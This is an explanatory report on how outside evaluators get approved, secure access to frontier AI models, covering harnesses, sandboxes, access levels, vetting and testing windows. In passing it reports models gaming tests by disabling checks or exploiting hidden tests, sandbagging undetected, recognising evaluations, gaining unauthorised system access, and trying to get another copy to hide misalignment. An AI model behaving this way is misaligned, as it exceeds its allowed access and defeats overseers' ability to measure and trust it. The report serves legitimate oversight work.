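# How third-party evaluators get secure, approved access to frontier AI models

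## What outside testing of frontier models involves

Third-party evaluation of an AI model is an assessment by an organisation separate from the company that built it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, usually large language models, such as OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Developers test their own models extensively. Outside evaluators check that work, bring methods and expertise that a developer may lack, and are less exposed to the commercial pressure that can lead a developer to miss things. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes several kinds of test. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published the report with Google's support. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help with harms such as a cyberattack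 or a biological weapon. Propensity tests check for deception, sabotage and other unwanted behaviour. In safeguard tests, evaluators try to break a model's protections, and human uplift studies examine how much a model helps people carry out harmful tasks.

Evaluators can test a model before or after its release. Pre-deployment testing usually uses a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from during or after training, and aims to find problems while the developer can still fix them or hold the model back. Testing after release covers what customers use. A good result in either case does not certify that a model is safe. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, said in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for that. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the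 nonprofit Redwood Research doubted that results show much about how a model behaves outside the specific settings of the test.

### The parts of a test

Many frontier models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights (the numbers that training produced) on its own servers. Other people can reach the model only through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), a channel through which their own programs send text to the model and receive its replies. Each request carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the account and what it may use.

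A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The software that runs it, called a harness, gives the model its tasks and tools, carries out the actions the model requests, and records or scores the result. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, the ten-member international network of government testing bodies, calls the harness an "evaluation framework" and uses "evaluation" for what many people call a benchmark. UK AISI built Inspect, a widely used open-source harness, and supplies more than 200 ready-made evaluations with it.

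When a test lets the model write and run code, the code runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should stop a mistaken or hostile command from affecting other systems.

Safeguards are technical measures that developers use to try to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests, and they also add safeguards outside it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions classifiers that scan a model's inputs and outputs in real time and block, for example, malware development. An evaluator testing a model's most dangerous capabilities may need a version with some safeguards switched off. How many safeguards a developer will switch off, and how much access it will give, vary a good deal.

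Developers often publish the results in a system card, a report released alongside a new model. NPR found that these reports can give little detail on how the results were obtained.

### One test from start to finish

UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the Inspect documentation, gives a toy example in which the model has to answer whether a file named bar.txt exists in the current directory. The evaluator's test file contains the question, the right answer ("Yes"), the contents of bar.txt, a tool named list_files, a scoring rule, and an instruction to create the sandbox with Docker, a common program for running isolated containers.

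The evaluator then connects a model to the harness. According to UK AISI's *Model Providers*, an evaluator connects an OpenAI model by storing the API key as a setting on the machine that runs the harness, then naming the model in the command that starts the test. An optional setting changes the web address that receives the requests. Connecting a model doesn't change the test, so an evaluator can finish its preparations before it has access to the model. UK AISI does this, and even drafts its reports of results before it connects the model.

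The run then goes as follows.

1. The harness starts a container and copies bar.txt into it.
2. The harness sends the question to the developer's API, together with a description of list_files: what the tool does and what input it takes.
3. The model, on the developer's servers, produces a structured request to use list_files on the current directory. It does not run the tool. UK AISI's *Custom Tools* is explicit that the model only generates the request and Inspect calls the function.
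4. The harness calls the function, which passes one command into the container: "ls", the standard instruction for listing a directory.
5. The listing comes back to the harness, which sends it to the API as the next message.
6. The model answers that the file exists.
7. The harness checks the answer against the expected "Yes" and writes the exchange to a log.

A serious test of hacking ability has the same structure, but the middle steps repeat many times. UK AISI often uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. The target can be a second container alongside the one that runs the model's commands. If a command takes too long or lacks permission, Inspect reports the error to the model, which can try another route. But a network failure between the harness and a remote service normally ends the attempt with an error.

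Scoring a captured flag is easy, because the model either found the text or did not. Open-ended answers need a grader, often another language model that follows a marking scheme written by subject experts, and UK AISI calibrates such graders against human experts' scores. Even an exact score can mislead. NAAIMES lists models that looked up benchmark answers online, disabled the checks they were failing, or found a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators therefore have a reason besides security to block internet access, and they need to read the logs as well as the scores.

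### Who controls which part

| Part | Where it runs | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its safeguards | The developer's servers | The developer |
| The API | The developer's servers | The developer |
| The API key | In the harness's settings | The developer issues and revokes it; the evaluator stores it |
| The harness | The evaluator's machines | The evaluator |
| The sandbox | The evaluator's machines or a hired cloud service | The evaluator, within any conditions that the developer sets |
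| The tasks, answers and scoring rule | In the harness | The evaluator or the benchmark's owner |

The API key should stay outside the sandbox, with the harness. Code that a model writes can read anything in the environment where it runs, so OpenAI advises its ordinary customers to keep their main API key out of that environment. Inspect's layout makes this separation fairly natural. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a harness that sits outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. The harness also makes the API calls, so the container in the bar.txt example needs no network connection.

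Neither the developer nor the evaluator can see the whole arrangement. In its general documentation for customers who host their own sandboxes, Anthropic commits to checking the key on every request, so a revoked key stops working at the next call, but it does not inspect the customer's sandbox. An evaluator with only API access cannot examine the system behind the model's name, and NAAIMES warns that a provider's configuration errors can degrade a model in ways that overall scores do not reveal. It recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores. An unreleased model may have no published scores, which makes the internal results that UK AISI asks developers to share more valuable.

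### Three approvals

Even with a working connection between the model and the test harness, whether the test should go ahead depends on three decisions, which the parties often make separately.

The developer approves the evaluator. Released models need little deliberation, since an ordinary customer account is enough to test the version everybody else uses. Approval is a more serious decision for an unreleased checkpoint or a model with reduced safeguards, because it lets an outsider use a commercially secret and possibly dangerous product. Hurel and colleagues count model theft, stolen credentials and access that outlasts the test among the risks.

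The evaluator, or whoever owns the benchmark, decides whether to accept the model. They may turn it away because running a test sends every question to the developer's servers, which exposes the test. A model that has trained on a benchmark's contents can score higher than it would on unseen questions, and NAAIMES suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce that risk. UK AISI goes further and wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme in 2026 that uses blind test data, which models cannot encounter in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Evaluators also have limited staff, so they must choose which models to test. In its first year, UK AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best then available.

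Even with a trusted evaluator and a suitable model, someone also has to approve the environment in which the model is tested, as the Inspect documentation shows. If an evaluator supplies no Docker configuration, Inspect generates one that turns off the container's network. If the evaluator supplies one, it replaces the generated file entirely. Docker allows outbound internet access by default, so the container can reach the internet if the evaluator's file omits the one line that turns the network off. UK AISI cautions that even with that line, a tool that works outside the container, such as a web search, can still reach the internet.

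It is less obvious who should give this last approval. The evaluator builds the environment and knows it best, and UK AISI designed its sandboxing toolkit to help an organisation's senior responsible owners and technical leads choose precautions case by case. But the model acting in that environment is the developer's. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from a misconfigured third-party environment, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, including verifying the sandbox's configuration before each evaluation. When a cyber test of a pre-release model needs the internet, Anthropic now works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond the targets, actions and networks the test permits.

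Different parties make these decisions because no single party can judge all the risks or bears all of them. A developer knows what its model might do and how much harm a leak would do, but it cannot tell whether a benchmark owner's questions will stay useful after the run. The benchmark owner may know nothing about the evaluator's network settings. If the sandbox fails, it may harm a company that had no part in the test. The parties' interests can also conflict. For example, a developer that has switched off safeguards has reason to record what the tester does, while an evaluator with private questions has reason to avoid being recorded.

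The number of parties involved also varies. UK AISI writes and runs many of its own tests, so it decides which models to test and how to build the environment. Another test might combine one organisation's benchmark, a second organisation's staff and harness, a cloud company's sandbox and the developer's API. Approval from one of these parties does not bind the others.

### The evaluators

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, put it at a few dozen organisations worldwide when he spoke to NPR. The main ones, and the main kinds, are these:

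- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures how far AI systems can carry out substantial general-purpose tasks.
- Apollo Research specialises in scheming, the covert pursuit by a model of goals that conflict with its developers' intentions.
- Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity.
- Transluce is an AI research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.
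- UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, by the count of Hurel and colleagues.
- US CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to NIST and, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* puts it, evaluates frontier models in partnership with leading American AI organisations.
- Benchmark owners write and maintain the tasks, and some keep part or all of their questions private.

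Outside evaluators have only recently had regular access to frontier models before release. METR, then named ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but a 2024 search of public information found no sign that it had received special access since. The search found little for other evaluators either. Google DeepMind had shared a model with UK AISI in a minimal way and had opened a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro to a small set of outside groups for some weeks. By 2026, access before release was much more common. US CAISI had voluntary testing agreements with frontier developers, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* argued that deeper access made government testers more effective. OpenAI gave Astra to SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, before its public release.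 Developers gave this access largely by choice, and evaluators told NPR in September 2026 that no common standards governed how they and the companies worked together.

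## What access an evaluator can be given

An evaluator who "had access" to a model before release may have had three days with an ordinary API, or a month with a version that never refuses a request, along with the developer's own test results. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into access to the model, information about it, and time. A developer can give a lot of one and little of another. They compiled the options for each from published evaluation reports and from research on open models, whose weights anyone can download.

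### Versions of the model

Black-box access is the simplest arrangement, in which the evaluator sends text to the model and reads what comes back. The results depend heavily on which version of the model is tested.

If the released product refuses to tell an evaluator how to culture a dangerous pathogen, the evaluator learns only that the safeguards held against that wording. The model may still be able to answer, in which case anyone who later finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards) could get the information. Testers therefore ask for versions with protections removed. With only the classifiers off, the model may still refuse because of its training. A helpful-only version was never trained to refuse, so its answers come closer to showing what the model can do. An evaluator who also has the protected version can compare the two and estimate how effective the protections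 are.

Evaluators may also get several checkpoints. An early one lets them start while the developer is still training the model, but the released model may differ from the one they tested. The difference can be small. In its survey response for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, Google DeepMind described "very minor fine-tuning changes" between the Gemini 3.1 Pro it tested and the one it released. The difference mattered more with GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that its final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that UK AISI could not run the tests needed to confirm this.

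Black-box access can also include the model's raw chain of thought. Current frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers often see only a summary. The full text helps an evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). It can also include a remark by the model that it seems to be in a test. But a model may leave revealing information out of its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without being detected. Raw reasoning is still useful, but an evaluator can conclude less from the absence of incriminating information in it.

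The Future of Life Institute's survey asked companies which of five options was the deepest access they had given any outside tester. OpenAI (for GPT-5.5) and Meta (for Muse Spark) picked a helpful-only or base model with no filters. OpenAI added that it shows the chain of thought to evaluators who need it. Google DeepMind picked an API with the safety filters disabled, where the model can still refuse requests because of its training. None of the three picked the two deeper options, which were fine-tuning without safety checks and direct access to the model's internals. The companies reported this themselves, but they have little reason to understate their openness to a body that grades them on it.

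### Access to more than the replies

Researchers were already arguing in 2024 that black-box access was not enough. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) is a short note on a paper of the same name, which Apollo contributed to with Stephen Casper and colleagues. Apollo wanted to establish how a system behaves and understand why, and a system's replies alone rarely explain the reasons for its behavior.

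Testing a model only through prompts can also miss some behaviours. A backdoor, for example, is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, and there are so many possible prompts that an evaluator will almost never hit the trigger by luck. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, cite the 2024 paper for the finding that black-box methods are unreliable at detecting backdoors and jailbreaks. They add that results depend heavily on how skilfully the evaluator draws a capability out, so a model that seems to lack a capability may only have been prompted badly.

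Grey-box access gives the evaluator a partial view of the model's internals, or some control over them. The simplest case is access to log-probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Suppose a model would answer "yes" to some worrying question once in a thousand times. Ten samples have about a 1% chance of including a "yes", but an evaluator who can see the log-probability of "yes" can get the one-in-a-thousand figure from a single request. Log-probabilities help less with long tasks, where success depends on thousands of tokens and on what the model's tools return.

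Fine-tuning access lets an evaluator train the model further on examples they choose. A fairly small amount of fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training suppressed, which gives a better idea of the most a determined person could get from the model. This is particularly useful when customers will be able to fine-tune the released model themselves. Grey-box access can also include the classifiers' responses. An evaluator who sees which requests a classifier caught, and with what result, can look for its weaknesses much faster than one who sees only a blocked reply.

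White-box access gives an evaluator full access to a model's internals. As a model works, each layer of its network passes numbers, called activations, to the next. An evaluator can record activations while the model handles two contrasting sets of prompts, such as honest and deceptive ones, and train a simple detector, called a probe, to tell them apart. The evaluator can then use the probe to check new runs for the same pattern. The evaluator can also change the activations to push the model towards a behaviour, without first finding a prompt that would produce it. Gradients, which show how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the output, make the search for weaknesses even more efficient. On open models, these methods have found harmful behaviour that tests of inputs and outputs missed. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them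 on a closed model.

### Apollo's case for white-box access

In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (May 2026), Apollo Research and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, give a more specific reason for evaluators to have access to activations. Recent models can often distinguish a test from real use and may behave better in the test. Apollo calls this evaluation awareness. It threatens to make evaluations unreliable, because a deceptive model that recognises tests would pass them.

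Apollo's clearest evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited o3's chain of thought and measured how often it then took covert actions. Removing its reasoning about being evaluated raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. So at least part of the model's good behaviour depended on its reasoning about being evaluated.

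That experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which a standard API does not allow, but it did not require access to activations. The argument for giving evaluators activations is that a model may be aware of a test without showing it in its chain of thought. For evidence, Apollo relies on Anthropic's work on its own models. Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested 0.8% of the time, while probes and a tool that puts activations into words found signs of unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. In later work with another such tool, Anthropic found signs of awareness in 16% of the tool's explanations, although the model never mentioned a test. These figures depend on the method used and none is a settled rate, but they suggest that an evaluator with only the chain of thought would have missed most cases.

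Apollo also wants "steerable endpoints", which would let outside testers use an API to suppress a model's internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview so that the models would treat the test as real, and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. A UK AISI team repeated Anthropic's approach on an open model and, according to gentic.news (2026), found that the steering did not act cleanly on the trait it targeted. The team thought Anthropic had probably found real test-gaming, but advised caution about safety claims that rest on steering.

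Apollo's broadest demand is that outside evaluators get whatever kinds of access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators do not need it. Apollo earns its money from such evaluations and so has an interest in better access, but the principle seems sound. If a developer needed a model's activations to conclude that the model was not changing its behavior for the test, an outsider who sees only text cannot check that conclusion.

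The main objection is security. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and in the worst case an attacker with activations and gradients could reconstruct parts of the model. A dishonest tester could also use a helpful-only version in a real cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by offering the deeper tools through an API, which keeps the weights on the company's servers, or by having evaluators work on site.

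The people who know how to build and supervise those arrangements are often the ones preparing the release. Some of the technical remedies are also immature. Secure enclaves, which let parties compute on data they cannot see, still require everyone to be online at the same time. Evaluators are short of staff too. METR told OpenAI that it would not test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity. Even if a developer offered full white-box access, few outside teams might have the staff to use it.

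### What the developer tells the evaluator

The second dimension is information, which is easier to provide than access to activations. Charnock and colleagues divide it into training data, the configuration in which customers will use the model, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards.

Even a little information about the model can change how an evaluator interprets a result. If the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's text) forbids a subject, the model's failure to discuss it doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. A list of the specialised topics in the training data shows evaluators where to look for dangerous knowledge. Developers can also share their internal results, at minimum through a yes-or-no statement. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Full reports and transcripts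 would let the evaluator check whether the developer had tested the model properly, but could expose details about pathogens or ways to bypass the safeguards.

Information about safeguards has had the most visible use. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI let UK AISI work with prototype safeguards and see the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the monitoring models' chains of thought. OpenAI says this made the stress tests more rigorous and weaknesses easier to find. An outside attacker would not start with this knowledge, so the results do not show how long the safeguards would hold against an ordinary criminal, and are more useful for finding weaknesses before attackers do.

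Some questions can't be answered without inside information, however good the access to the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents that developers use in their own work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and non-public details of how they used and monitored AI internally. Using this access and information, METR judged that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises it. Tests of the models could provide evidence about ability and motive, but not about whether anyone would notice, because that depends on the company's monitoring.

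### Time and the number of attempts

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks, but evaluators have usually had less time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, is the most convenient list of testing periods. Miclchen compiled it with an AI model, then spot-checked it and made some corrections, so individual entries may contain errors. The list also omits the many tests whose length nobody disclosed. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index and its 2026 successor add the longest period that certain companies said they gave any evaluator.

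| Model | Evaluator | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Longest for any evaluator | Over 3 weeks, at most 5 | Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Longest for any evaluator | Over 2 weeks, at most 3 | Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Apollo Research and UK AISI | Under a week | Charnock and colleagues |
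| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Longest for any evaluator | Over 2 weeks, at most 3 | Future of Life Institute |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Longest for any evaluator | Over 2 weeks, at most 3 | Future of Life Institute |

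There is no sign here that access windows are getting longer, and Google DeepMind's longest one got shorter. xAI reported an unusually long window of more than five weeks for Grok 4 in 2025 but did not name the evaluators. Some evaluators get no access before release. For example, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in advance but had no early access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*.

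A short access window mostly allows an evaluator to run the tests it already has. Charnock and colleagues think that three weeks or less is usually too short to design new methods, build software around an unfamiliar model or repeat failed runs. For example, Apollo received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. The system card therefore provides less evidence about the model's capacity for deception than Apollo's access to two checkpoints might suggest.

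Longer windows, however, tie up the developer's staff and may delay a release. If the developer keeps training the model during those 20 business days, even a thorough report may describe an outdated version.

Even when the tests are ready, time limits how many attempts an evaluator can make, and the number of attempts limits what a failure can prove. Suppose a model tries a hacking task *n* times and never succeeds. Its true chance of success on each try, *p*, need not be zero. If the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no success at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

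*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 10 failed attempts, an evaluator still cannot rule out a success rate as high as about 26%, and it takes 100 failures to lower that bound to about 3%. Even a 3% rate matters if attackers can keep trying, because someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Rate limits, the caps on how much an account may send to an API in a given period, restrict how many attempts an evaluator can make. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators had higher quotas than customers but still faced explicit caps. If a cap allows 200 long attempts a day, shared among 40 tasks, the evaluator can make 35 attempts at each task in a week. If all 35 fail, the upper bound on the model's success rate at that task is about 8%. Four weeks allow 140 attempts, which would lower the bound to about 2% if they all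 failed. Doubling the quota would achieve as much as doubling the time, and is probably easier for a developer to grant.

The formula accounts only for random variation between attempts. A hundred failures with a poor prompt, or with tools the model cannot use well, are weak evidence of what a better-prepared user would achieve. An evaluator also needs the extra weeks to improve the prompts and tools, and a higher quota does not replace that time.

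### Three proposed levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level before it. The levels are a proposed way to describe arrangements, and companies are free to mix them.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When the researchers think it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box API, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Outline of training topics, system prompt, the model's tools and permissions, statements about internal results, description and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model that poses low systemic risk |
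| AL2 | Adds unfiltered fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Adds tool configurations, settings used when the model runs, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Adds full access to activations, gradients and classifiers, and fine-tuning towards a goal that the evaluator defines | Adds a detailed breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, internal access rules | More than 20 business days | A step-change in capability, a release decision that depends on the results, or tools that make white-box access safe |

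The researchers match the levels to three standards in the EU code, with AL1 as the minimum. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, because they think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and expect that existing technical and legal safeguards could handle any remaining risks. Their account of time is the weakest part, because they describe AL1 as giving evaluators minimal time and AL2 as giving longer windows, yet set 20 business days for both.

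That figure also makes AL1 more demanding than it looks. By mid-2026 the leading American companies were offering much of the model access in AL1, including helpful-only versions and raw reasoning. But the longest window for GPT-5.5 was at most three weeks, or 15 business days, and UK AISI had only three days with Opus 4.6. These tests were therefore too short to meet AL1, which the researchers call a minimum.

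More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. An evaluator with log-probabilities needs fewer samples, which helps when time is short. A developer nervous about disclosing its training methods might offer deeper access to the model instead of documents. But these substitutions have narrow limits. Evaluators cannot read a thousand pages of internal reports in three days, and an evaluator who can only send prompts may miss a backdoor even with complete knowledge of the training data.

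### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR fairly generous access for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails, as well as access to Sol's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from the pilot behind the Frontier Risk Report and supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, its coding harness. The guide matters because a poorly suited harness can make a model look weaker than it is. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the report before publication.

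METR wanted to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. But Sol cheated, in one task by packing exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated.

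| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given: beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Each way of scoring a cheating attempt has a fault. Counting it as a failure can make the horizon too short, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the numbers as a robust measurement.

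Deeper access to the model would have done little to solve this problem. Activations might help explain why Sol cheated, but the problem was that the tasks could be cheated on. METR thinks the harness prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. Fixing this would mean repairing the tasks, varying the wording and running them again, which takes time and a large quota.

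METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend in AI progress. So on the question that mattered most for release, METR relied more on the information in the package than on its own measurement, and its conclusion is only as independent as those scores.

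METR was cautiously positive about Sol's behaviour because OpenAI had caught and reported incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that monitoring that catches clumsy misbehaviour would probably catch worse. But if a later model shows much less misbehaviour, it may have improved, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR says evaluators cannot tell which from a conventional pre-release test, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

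OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra's chain of thought was also harder to monitor. This does not show that Astra was hiding anything, because OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Still, an outside evaluator with API access and the raw reasoning would again struggle to tell how much of the drop in flags reflected better behaviour.

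In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements to give four outside evaluators more than API access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are to receive checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, as each assessment requires. Apollo's part alone will occupy six people for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting what happens inside models, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training. In January, Charnock and colleagues had found no example of outsiders doing this kind of work on a closed model.

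## How evaluators are approved and on what terms

No licence or certificate entitles an organisation to test an unreleased AI model. Neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A private evaluator therefore needs the developer's agreement, and the developer largely controls the terms.

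In outline, the developer invites an evaluator or accepts its application, then checks its expertise and security. The two agree on what the test will cover, and the evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), receives access and runs the test. The evaluator then sends the developer its report for review, publishes what it is allowed to, and gives up its access.

Developers have made different parts of this process public. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Anthropic has described the security practices it asks of outside testers, and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute how deep its outside testers' access was and how long it lasted. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gave something like a joint account in its August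 2025 report on third-party assessments. But the Forum notes that its members' approaches often differ, and the report covers practices that members have only considered as well as ones they use, so it is hard to attribute any practice to a particular company.

### Selection and vetting

OpenAI describes selection mostly as an invitation. It mentions working with "qualified assessor organizations" that have deep expertise in particular risks, but it does not define "qualified", so an organisation that OpenAI turns away has no published standard to appeal to.

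The Forum is a little more specific. It wants assessors to have expertise that matches the risk, such as biosecurity knowledge for tests on biological weapons, a rigorous and well-documented method, and strict data handling, confidentiality and access controls. It also expects them to show that they can handle privileged access before they receive any. Whether a developer brings in an outsider depends on how close the model is to a dangerous-capability threshold, how the developer will release it, and what expertise the developer already has. These factors are sensible, but the developer decides how to weigh them.

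Companies have reasons to be selective, and the Forum points out that outside evaluators' methods vary in quality. But a new evaluator has little chance to show it can be trusted with an unreleased model until a developer gives it access to one, so developers will tend to go back to the organisations they know.

The pool of evaluators is already small and closely connected. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of frontier companies, who often share professional networks and have similar ideas about AI risk. If a company chooses evaluators who think as it does, their agreement with the company is weaker evidence than it looks.

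Some researchers can apply for help without an invitation. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, for example, offers API credits for safety research. Credits make testing cheaper, but credits alone don't give anyone access to an unreleased checkpoint.

Evaluators can also refuse, as METR did with GPT-5.5. SecureBio reserves the right to modify or decline an evaluation if protections against harmful use of its testing are inadequate. This gives evaluators some leverage, though perhaps not much over a developer that can release its model without the evaluation.

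Private organizations vet evaluators for now, but public bodies have started to work on their own criteria. In its notice *Qualification requirements for external evaluators of GPAI models with systemic risk* (2026), the European Commission asked experts what qualifications and independence outside evaluators should need under the EU's code of practice. California will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

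### What the outsider agrees to do

System cards may describe quite different kinds of work as external testing. OpenAI distinguishes three forms.

| Form | What the outsider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Applies its own methods to reach a conclusion about a capability or risk | METR's time-horizon tests and SecureBio's virology test |
| Methodology review | Examines OpenAI's methods and results, and recommends changes | Review of the worst-case tests of gpt-oss |
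| Expert probing | Tries the model on realistic specialist tasks and records a judgement in a survey | Biology scenarios for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 |

The gpt-oss review shows why a developer might ask outsiders to review its tests rather than run them. OpenAI intended to release the model's weights, so a malicious user could retrain it. To estimate the worst such a user could do, OpenAI fine-tuned the model adversarially and measured whether it reached the "High" level for biological or cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure for this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. Their feedback changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published explanations for the recommendations it rejected.

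This check is useful but limited, because the reviewers judged results that OpenAI had produced. The Forum acknowledges that a methodology review cannot catch implementation errors or problems that emerge only when somebody runs the test. An evaluator who repeats the test might find them. The Forum suggests repeating tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold, since a small mistake there could change what the developer does.

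Expert probing has a different weakness, because it relies on specialists to guess what a novice could do with a model's answers. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, specialists used a helpful-only model on biological scenarios of their own and scored how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. They could notice things that a fixed set of questions would miss. The human uplift studies described earlier exist partly to replace their guesses about novices with measurements.

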